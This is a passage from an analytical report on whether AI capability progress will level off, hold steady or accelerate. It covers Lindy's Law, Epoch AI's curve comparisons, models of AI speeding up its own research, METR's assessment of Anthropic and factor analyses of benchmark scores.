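| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 22% |
| 2023, start of METR's 131-day trend | 3 | 40% |
| 2024, start of METR's 89-day trend | 2 | 50% |

Alexander's wording fits the lower rows better. He writes that a prediction of when a mysterious trend will change shape should depend on how long ago it last did so. METR's doubling time appears to have shortened in 2023 or 2024, which puts the chance of another change within two years at 40% to 50%. Lindy's Law concerns only when a trend will change, and the next change could be a further acceleration, so even the 22% is not the chance that AI progress levels off.

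The choice of trend also determines what "continuing" would mean. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon doubled every seven months for seven more years, it would reach about 25 years of full-time work. If it doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 4,500 years. Planned Obsolescence doubts that the measure would still mean much by then, because people split projects of that size into smaller tasks and work on them in parallel. METR's measure may therefore be unable to express Lindy's median outcome for the fast trend.

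Another weakness is the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment. People notice a trend once it has gone on long enough to be impressive. Suppose that trends attract attention only in the second half of their lives, and that the observer is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that half. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance of it ending within two more years then rises from 22% to 44%, and the median remaining life falls to 28 months.

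Comparisons with past trends have a similar bias, because most short-lived trends have been forgotten. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which held for more than 50 years. When Gordon Moore published his observation in 1965, he had about six years of data, so Lindy's Law would have put the chance of another 50 years at 6/56, or 11%. People still talk about Moore's law because it lasted despite that low chance. Even so, its original rate did not hold, since Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975.

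The rule is meant for cases of complete ignorance, and Alexander grants that AI is not one of them. He notes that forecasters know a good deal about data centres and their cost, and that those who study the inputs expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential data on the company's training runs, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR also stressed that it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even so, inspecting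 the inputs gives better grounds for a one-year forecast than the age of the trend does.

Knowledge of the inputs can also give reason to expect a slowdown. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the fast growth since 2024 would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once a sizeable share of compute spending went to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can expand it much faster than the budget as a whole. But its share can rise from 1% to 50% only once, and after that it can grow little faster than total spending. This argument gives a cause and a date, as Alexander asks sceptics to do. Growth on checkable tasks was still exponential in November 2026, but that does not refute the forecast, because a return to doubling every seven months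 would also be exponential and the forecast has another year to run.

### Whether a forecast without a bend is incomplete

Critics of exponential forecasts reply that a forecast should include the eventual slowdown. An exponential is certain to be wrong eventually, and it contains no estimate of when. Forecasters who use a sigmoid have to commit to a ceiling and a date, which may also be wrong but which other people can dispute. Ignoring the slowdown doesn't protect anyone from its effects, just as an investor who never considers a crash still loses money in one. These critics want every forecaster to state at least a range for the ceiling and the midpoint. They argue that if forecasters had asked when larger language models alone would stop producing gains, they could have seen sooner that progress would have to come from somewhere else.

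The usual answer is that an exponential is a local approximation. Engineers treat a spring's force as proportional to how far they stretch it. Springs deform if stretched too far, but the formula works well for small stretches, and engineers can use it without knowing exactly where it fails. A forecaster can similarly extend the trend only to 2028, without knowing exactly when it will bend. On this view, adding a bend improves a forecast only if the forecaster has some idea where to put it. Otherwise, the fitted ceiling mostly reflects noise in the last few data points, and people tend to place the present near the curve's midpoint.

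A forecast that puts the bend in the wrong place can be less accurate than one that leaves it out. The logistic curve in the first table has a ceiling of 100 and a value of 3 in year 5. A forecaster who assumes in year 5 that growth is at its midpoint will predict a ceiling of 6, which the real curve passes a little over a year later. By year 10, this forecast is more than eight times too low, while a simple exponential is only twice too high. The exponential stays more accurate until about year 14. After that, its error grows without limit, while the midpoint forecast remains about 16 times too low.

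The comparison with a spring makes an exponential trend look more reliable than it is, because an engineer can keep a spring within its safe range, while exponential growth quickly carries a quantity out of any range. With a doubling time of 131 days, a ceiling 1,000 times higher delays the slowdown by only about three and a half years. A forecaster who can defend even a rough estimate of the ceiling on an AI capability can therefore estimate roughly when its growth will slow, and should include that slowdown in a ten-year forecast.

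## The view that progress is speeding up

METR's doubling times have shortened since 2023. Some people expect them to keep shortening because AI systems now help build better AI systems, so each generation could arrive sooner than the last. The measurements are good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested for a change of pace by fitting curves to early data and checking how well they predicted later results. It used four measures:

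- the ECI, with data going back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from several sets of maths problems;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, so on all four measures a straight line means steady progress and an upward bend means acceleration. Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the measure and t is time.

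| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
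| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b · exp(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

None of these curves levels off, so a slowdown could have appeared mainly as a second line with a shallower slope. The comparison can therefore show that progress sped up during the period, but not whether an S-curve would have predicted the results better.

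For each measure, Epoch AI began with the first few results, fitted all eight curves and recorded how far each missed the results that followed. It then added one more result and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cutoff. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and its conclusions held in all four.

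Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across the three measures, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance, and their line was then two to three times as steep as the line for other models. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

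Separating reasoning models from other models also relies on hindsight, because nobody working at the earliest cutoffs, months before o1-preview, could have drawn a separate line for them. The curve is therefore better as a description of what happened than as evidence of what a forecaster could have known. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" is shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

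WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This suggests that a new training method sped up progress where it applied. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they might not reveal a change in slope even if there was one.

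### How AI could speed up its own development

AI systems can speed up AI research by writing code, running experiments and producing training data for their successors. If better AI makes research faster, the growth rate depends on the level that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = g · A^(1 + ε)

Here A is the level of AI technology, which starts at 1, g is the initial growth rate and ε is the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is g · A^ε. With no feedback, ε is zero, the growth rate stays at g, and A grows exponentially as exp(gt). With positive feedback, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the solution is:

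A = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

This is hyperbolic growth. The bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(εg), when A becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. This growth is hyperbolic, with ε at about 0.15. The doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on, which add up to exactly 60 months.

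| Year | Growth with a fixed doubling time | Growth with shrinking doubling times | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 4.3-fold | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 16-fold | 29-fold | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 64-fold | 415-fold | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 256-fold | 40,000-fold | 1.2 months |
| 4.5 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 0.6 months |
| 5 | 1,024-fold | Infinite | – |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before year 5. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, points out that frictions in finite systems typically lower the growth rate long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. The report says that nobody knows when those frictions would take hold in AI research.

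Adding Verhulst's ceiling K to the equation gives this curve:

dA/dt = g · A^(1 + ε) · (1 − A/K)

With ε at 0.15, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches about 13% of the ceiling and then falls. The inflection point comes later, at about 54%. Progress with a rising growth rate could therefore be on the lower part of an S-curve.

Acceleration also brings the ceiling closer in time. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, growth with a fixed six-month doubling time would need ten years to get there, and the hyperbolic example would need less than four and a half. Making the ceiling another thousand times higher would give the first process five more years but the second less than five more months. (These figures ignore the slowdown near the ceiling.)

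Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli starts from a standard equation for technological progress:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work, and β is positive because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their output grows as A^η because better technology gets more research out of each chip. Substituting A^η for R gives ε = λη − β. Growth accelerates only if the ratio λη/β, which Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns, is above 1.

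People still do some of the research, however, and this limits total research output. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). He sets σ, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, at 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. For this limit to rise fast enough, λμ must exceed (1 − σ)β, which Tadepalli expresses as capability returns above 1.

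Growth requires AI researchers to get more work out of each chip and to do more of the research tasks. AI researchers that use chips more efficiently still have to wait for people to do the tasks they can't. If they can do nearly every task but get no more work out of each chip, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast AI research becomes more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

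The central estimate also implies a much gentler acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. With returns of 1.07, a tenfold increase in all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by about 17%. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress further. It also holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed. AI companies are adding both, so progress could accelerate for years without meeting Tadepalli's conditions.

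### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

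Overall, METR also judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR's staff did not all agree on it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The choice of models affects the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Luisa Rodriguez, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Tadepalli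 checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but became convinced it was right.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes the result more surprising. If better algorithms account for 46% of progress, as in the estimate cited earlier, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve about 3.2 times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed.

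METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, AI would be adding about 0.8 times the old rate and everything else about 0.2 times. Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although Anthropic's staff reported early signs that it might soon.

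Employees' own estimates are far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, overall progress could still be only twice as fast. If waiting for experiments and training runs took 45% of a project's time and got no faster, doing everything else 12 times as fast would only halve the project's length.

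METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. By the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code had reached eight times its 2021–2024 level. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

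The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. Those reasons are plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the number that matters most to the feedback argument.

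The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the benchmark estimate itself. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which would produce a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Benjamin Todd had also warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a single result might reflect an increase in compute that could not continue.

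Anthropic's published figures allow a rough check. Its best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend line. At 1.9 times the old rate, the models would gain about 26 points in a year. Subtracting Mythos Preview's extra 5.8 points leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old rate, which is close to Ord's figure. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line. This fits Ord's interpretation well, since an unusually large training run would raise one model's score without raising that of its smaller successor.

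But later models suggest that a single jump is not the whole explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with one jump. METR's data also include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a jump followed by slower growth should have lowered it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. That may be true, but it cannot settle the argument for anyone who has not seen the evidence.

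Another objection, made by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity on the blog Hyperdimensional, is that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. When AI models write code, design experiments and generate data at Anthropic, they use inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Every leading developer has expanded its inference compute enormously. The employee distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools did, from "strong recursion", in which it designs its successor without people. The employee finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion.

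This objection limits what we can conclude from the 80% estimate. Research by AI can speed up because the models have improved or because the company runs more copies of them. Tadepalli's equation holds the number of chips fixed, so its feedback includes only the improvement in the models. Extra copies produce real progress, but the resulting acceleration lasts only while the company keeps expanding its computing power quickly.

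Anthropic's statements broadly agree with METR's. The company's threshold for stronger precautions is AI causing two years of progress in one. In August it put its speed-up below that level, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private data, according to Rodriguez. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Days before the review appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had.

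### One steeper line or a continuing acceleration

A single new component technology, such as reasoning training, raises the growth rate only until its gains run out. If research is self-reinforcing, the rate keeps rising until something limits it.

Epoch AI's results look more like the effect of a new component. The reasoning split, which gives each group of models a constant slope, predicted better overall than the continuously bending curves. The timing also rules out AI-driven research as the main cause. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Matheus Popst noted in an Alignment Forum comment that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He bases the timing of that help on his own impressions, but few people would place it as early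 as April 2024. April 2024 is also five months before o1-preview, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning training contributed.

Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, in line with the LessWrong post that predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. According to Epoch AI, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth of reinforcement learning for only one or two more years. If reinforcement learning explained the whole acceleration, growth should have started to slow between early 2026 and early 2027.

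At Anthropic, growth sped up instead. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the past year with Anthropic's growth before October 2025. Reasoning training may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only in February 2025. But the new acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, so METR's assessment is better evidence of feedback than Epoch AI's comparison. It is still not conclusive, because METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

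Two separate increases in the growth rate can also look like a smooth curve. If reasoning training raised the growth rate in 2024 and a larger training run raised it again in 2026, a hyperbola might fit the whole period well even though neither increase caused the other. The date at which the hyperbola predicts infinite growth would then depend on how far apart the two increases happened to be.

Telling these apart requires evidence that the growth rate kept rising after October 2025. METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, and lists them among the reasons its estimate may be too low. The published benchmark data are too sparse to confirm this. The interval for the average speed-up over the year is 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to tell reliably whether the second half was faster than the first.

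More models will narrow that interval, but even a rising growth rate could come from running more AI researchers on more chips. A better test would compare progress with how much inference compute a company devotes to research. If progress kept accelerating after that amount stopped growing, better models would be the likely cause. If it slowed, much of the earlier acceleration probably came from adding compute.

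## The view that general-purpose AI is a category with no single curve

Some people think AI progress has no single curve, though arguments about whether it is slowing, holding steady or speeding up assume that it does. An S-curve suits a technology with one way of working and one main limit. In their view, asking where AI as a whole sits on an S-curve makes no more sense than asking where medicine does.

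### Many technologies under one name

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". Her examples include programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text. She says the term began as marketing, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a similarly mixed set of problems as they sought funding for a 1956 summer project.

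In *The myth of the monolith*, published by the Brookings Institution think tank, Kerry and Mishra (2025) make a similar case, calling AI "a sprawling field of interlocking techniques, tools, and capabilities". They collected more than 20,000 tasks from an online directory of AI test results and sorted them into fields such as medical diagnostics and robotics. That count overstates the variety of technologies, because one model can attempt many of the tasks. Their examples are more persuasive. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini language models, but also AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather.

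AI systems have different limits and approach them at different times. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in CASP, the main contest for predicting protein structures, which is close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. That left little room for improvement on that measure, while the best language models that year could only do tasks that take people a few seconds. Physics limits weather models, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until day-by-day forecasts become unreliable after about two weeks. Driverless cars have to cope with rare events on the road, and their operators need permission from regulators.

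Bender's argument works less well for general-purpose AI, which is a narrower category. She writes that the systems under the AI label are all purpose-built, but a single leading model can now translate, write code and describe a photograph. A better argument is that systems count as general-purpose AI because of what they can do, however they do it. Laws on general-purpose AI add numerical thresholds to this definition. In 2020 the systems in this category were base models. Reasoning models followed in 2024, and the leading systems now work as agents that use tools for hours at a time. A system with an entirely different design would also count once it could do enough kinds of task. A chart of the best general-purpose AI therefore tracks a series of designs rather than a single one, much like the airspeed record, which passed from propeller planes to jets.

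### Methods, applications and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI by stage as well as by type. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate AI methods, applications and adoption, and argue that "the three happen at different timescales". They deliberately left the word "a" out of the title, explaining in their newsletter of the same name that their views apply to "the whole umbrella of technologies that are collectively referred to as AI". By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies, such as electricity, whose effects took decades to arrive.

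In Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, each stage has its own measure and its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliable results, last-mile problems |
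| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress can level off at one stage while it continues at another. Reasoning models raised benchmark scores sharply from late 2024, but nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Usage jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, a product change that benchmark scores would not have shown. Narayanan's slides make a similar comparison for adoption. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

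Even within one stage, people can misread a short stretch of a curve. Kerry and Mishra call ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within months unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those were curious early users, and that the next 100 million took about a year. Their correction was fair, but the slowdown did not mark a ceiling, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

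Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving rapidly, because organisations and laws change slowly. They should not be counted among those who think capability is levelling off. They write that people should not adopt their view because a model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough. Their argument is meant to hold in either case, so it offers no forecast of capability.

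### General-purpose AI and general-purpose technologies

"General-purpose AI" sounds like an example of a "general-purpose technology", but economists use the second term for a technology that changes many industries, even if the device itself does only one thing. The steam engine only turned heat into motion. A very capable AI system that nobody used would be general-purpose AI without being a general-purpose technology. (The letters GPT add to the confusion. Economists use them for general-purpose technologies, while in OpenAI's model names they stand for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

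In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those industries. The last two reinforce each other. Better electric motors encourage factory owners to design new machines, and demand for those machines gives engineers a reason to improve the motors.

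In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue that AI does not meet these criteria. They found that AI had many uses but few firms relied on it. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. They also argue that AI improves through joint advances in algorithms, chips and data rather than through a single core invention, and that older software or people can often do the same work. They prefer to call AI a "large technical system", a term for infrastructure whose parts have to develop together.

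Their adoption figures predate ChatGPT and no longer support the conclusion. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a computing magazine, argues that models like those behind ChatGPT turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology because they can converse about anything and take on specific uses. By 2024, 78% of companies in a McKinsey survey used some kind of AI. That survey covers mainly large corporations, so its result isn't directly comparable with the Census figure, but the change is too large for sampling alone to explain.

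The argument that AI depends on joint advances in algorithms, chips and data has held up better. If it is right, a chip shortage could slow many kinds of AI at once, even though they are different technologies.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) study only generative AI, partly because people use the word "AI" too broadly for a coherent discussion of AI's effect on productivity. They ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope.

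The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread through workplaces, and then its direct contribution to growth ended. Suppose such an invention raises output per hour by 10% and takes 20 years to spread. It would add an average of about half a percentage point to annual growth over that period. The dynamo, which generates electricity, also led to new products and new ways of organising factories. If it produced another invention with the same effect every five years, four would be spreading at any time, and together they would add about 1.9 points a year for as long as new ones kept coming. The microscope made research itself more productive. If a similar tool shortened the gap between inventions from five years to four, the contribution would rise to about 2.4 points a year.

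Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They are cautious about the size and timing of the gains, and cite a McKinsey finding that 80% of firms using generative AI had seen no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Their classification is therefore better evidence for a long series of gains than for any particular growth rate.

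### Forecasting transport and forecasting steam locomotives

A comparison with vehicles shows why the choice of category matters. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who borrows the comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, container ships and rockets, almost any claim about vehicles would be true of only a small fraction of them.

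Narrower categories of technology are easier to forecast. In July 1938 the British steam locomotive *Mallard* reached 203 km/h, which is still the official record for steam. An engineer who predicted then that steam locomotives were near their top speed would have been right, and could have given reasons, such as the strain on heavy pistons and rods moving back and forth. The same prediction about trains in general would have been wrong, since Japan's first Shinkansen trains ran at 210 km/h in daily service from 1964 and a French TGV reached 575 km/h in a 2007 test. To forecast progress in "transport", the engineer would first have had to choose whether to measure speed, cost or the weight of goods carried.

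A category can keep improving after all its current members have levelled off, but calling AI a category doesn't help predict when, or whether, the next method will arrive. It also makes it hard to refute the claim that general-purpose AI will keep improving, because any future system counts in the claim's favour, whatever its design.

The trend also depends on which technologies the category includes. Suppose companies spend $99 billion a year on older kinds of AI and $1 billion on a new kind. Spending on the older kinds grows by 10% a year, while spending on the new kind doubles.

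| Year | Older kinds ($ billion) | New kind ($ billion) | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 159 | 32 | 25% |
| 10 | 257 | 1,024 | 82% |

The growth rate of total spending rises, although neither part's does, because the total's rate is an average of the parts' rates, weighted by their size, and the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total each year. If each part grows at a constant continuous rate, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the weighted variance of those rates, so the total seems to accelerate faster when the parts' rates differ more. An analyst who left out the new kind would report steady growth of 10%.

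*AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four ways of deciding which patents are about AI and finds that both the number of patents and their growth depend on the method. The smallest set, selected with the latest AI keywords, had the strongest signs of a general-purpose technology, including high growth. This is partly expected, because the latest keywords describe technologies that have recently grown fast.

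One type of AI can also replace another. According to Kerry and Mishra, companies increasingly use generative AI for jobs that once needed specialised systems, such as fraud detection. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of companies using any AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, while the share using generative AI rose from 33% to 71%. (Kerry and Mishra describe the first pair of figures as the share using generative AI, but the narrowing gap they report, from 22 points to 7, only makes sense if those figures cover all AI.) Use of specialised fraud-detection systems could therefore level off because customers had switched to generative AI, without any slowdown in fraud detection.

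The time horizon is less sensitive to this kind of mixing because it tracks only the best system. But it still depends on which systems are counted. An analyst who decided in 2024 that reasoning models were a different technology would have left out the steeper of Epoch AI's two trend lines and drawn a much flatter curve.

### How closely test scores move together

The best reply to the category argument is that today's general-purpose systems have so much in common that one curve may describe them well enough. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) describes two waves of unification in machine learning. In the first, deep learning, which trains large networks on raw data, displaced many methods tailored to individual problems. In the second, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, spread across the field. Leading American developers also depend on a few chip designers,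 and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of their advanced chips.

If general-purpose AI systems are one technology, a model that does well on one benchmark should usually do well on others. Psychologists check for this kind of pattern with factor analysis. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on the rest, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. Researchers apply the method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

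The arithmetic is simple when every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r, and r is not negative. With K benchmarks, the largest share of the variation in standardised scores that one number per model can account for is:

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

This share would be 8% if twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79.

The second case is close to what Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and one component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Earlier, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that share to be 66% in a much larger and more varied group of models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in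 AGI*, found 90% in a small group, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

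In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. The studies are not fully independent, since the second and third use scores from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. But the pattern is strong enough that a single number predicts much of how a language model will do on a new benchmark.

Researchers agree less about how many other factors there are. Zhu's main test, which compares the data with random numbers, kept only one factor. The same kind of test supported up to three factors in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where the first explained almost 70% of the variation, and five in Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues found eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), using 60 models, 44 benchmarks and a looser rule. A wider set of benchmarks can reveal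 more separate skills, and the rule for keeping a factor also affects the count.

The extra factors seem to add only a little. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid or practical work, such as GDPval, from scores on the other benchmarks. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which worked best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

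Part of the common factor reflects time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment to a three-factor version, and the first factor's share of the variation common to several benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. So even among models released around the same time, a model that does well on some benchmarks tends to do well on others.

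Krakauer nevertheless argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from only four models. Four models with random scores on four benchmarks would typically give about 60%, so we can infer almost nothing about specialisation from the 64%.

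Another part of Krakauer's evidence has a similar weakness. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialised skills. But the common factor weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Only the pattern of correlations across pairs of benchmarks could reveal specialisation. Scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test, still rose and fell together, as did scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and HumanEval, a programming test. With 19 models, specialisation is a reasonable hypothesis rather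 than a firm result.

### One technology or shared inputs

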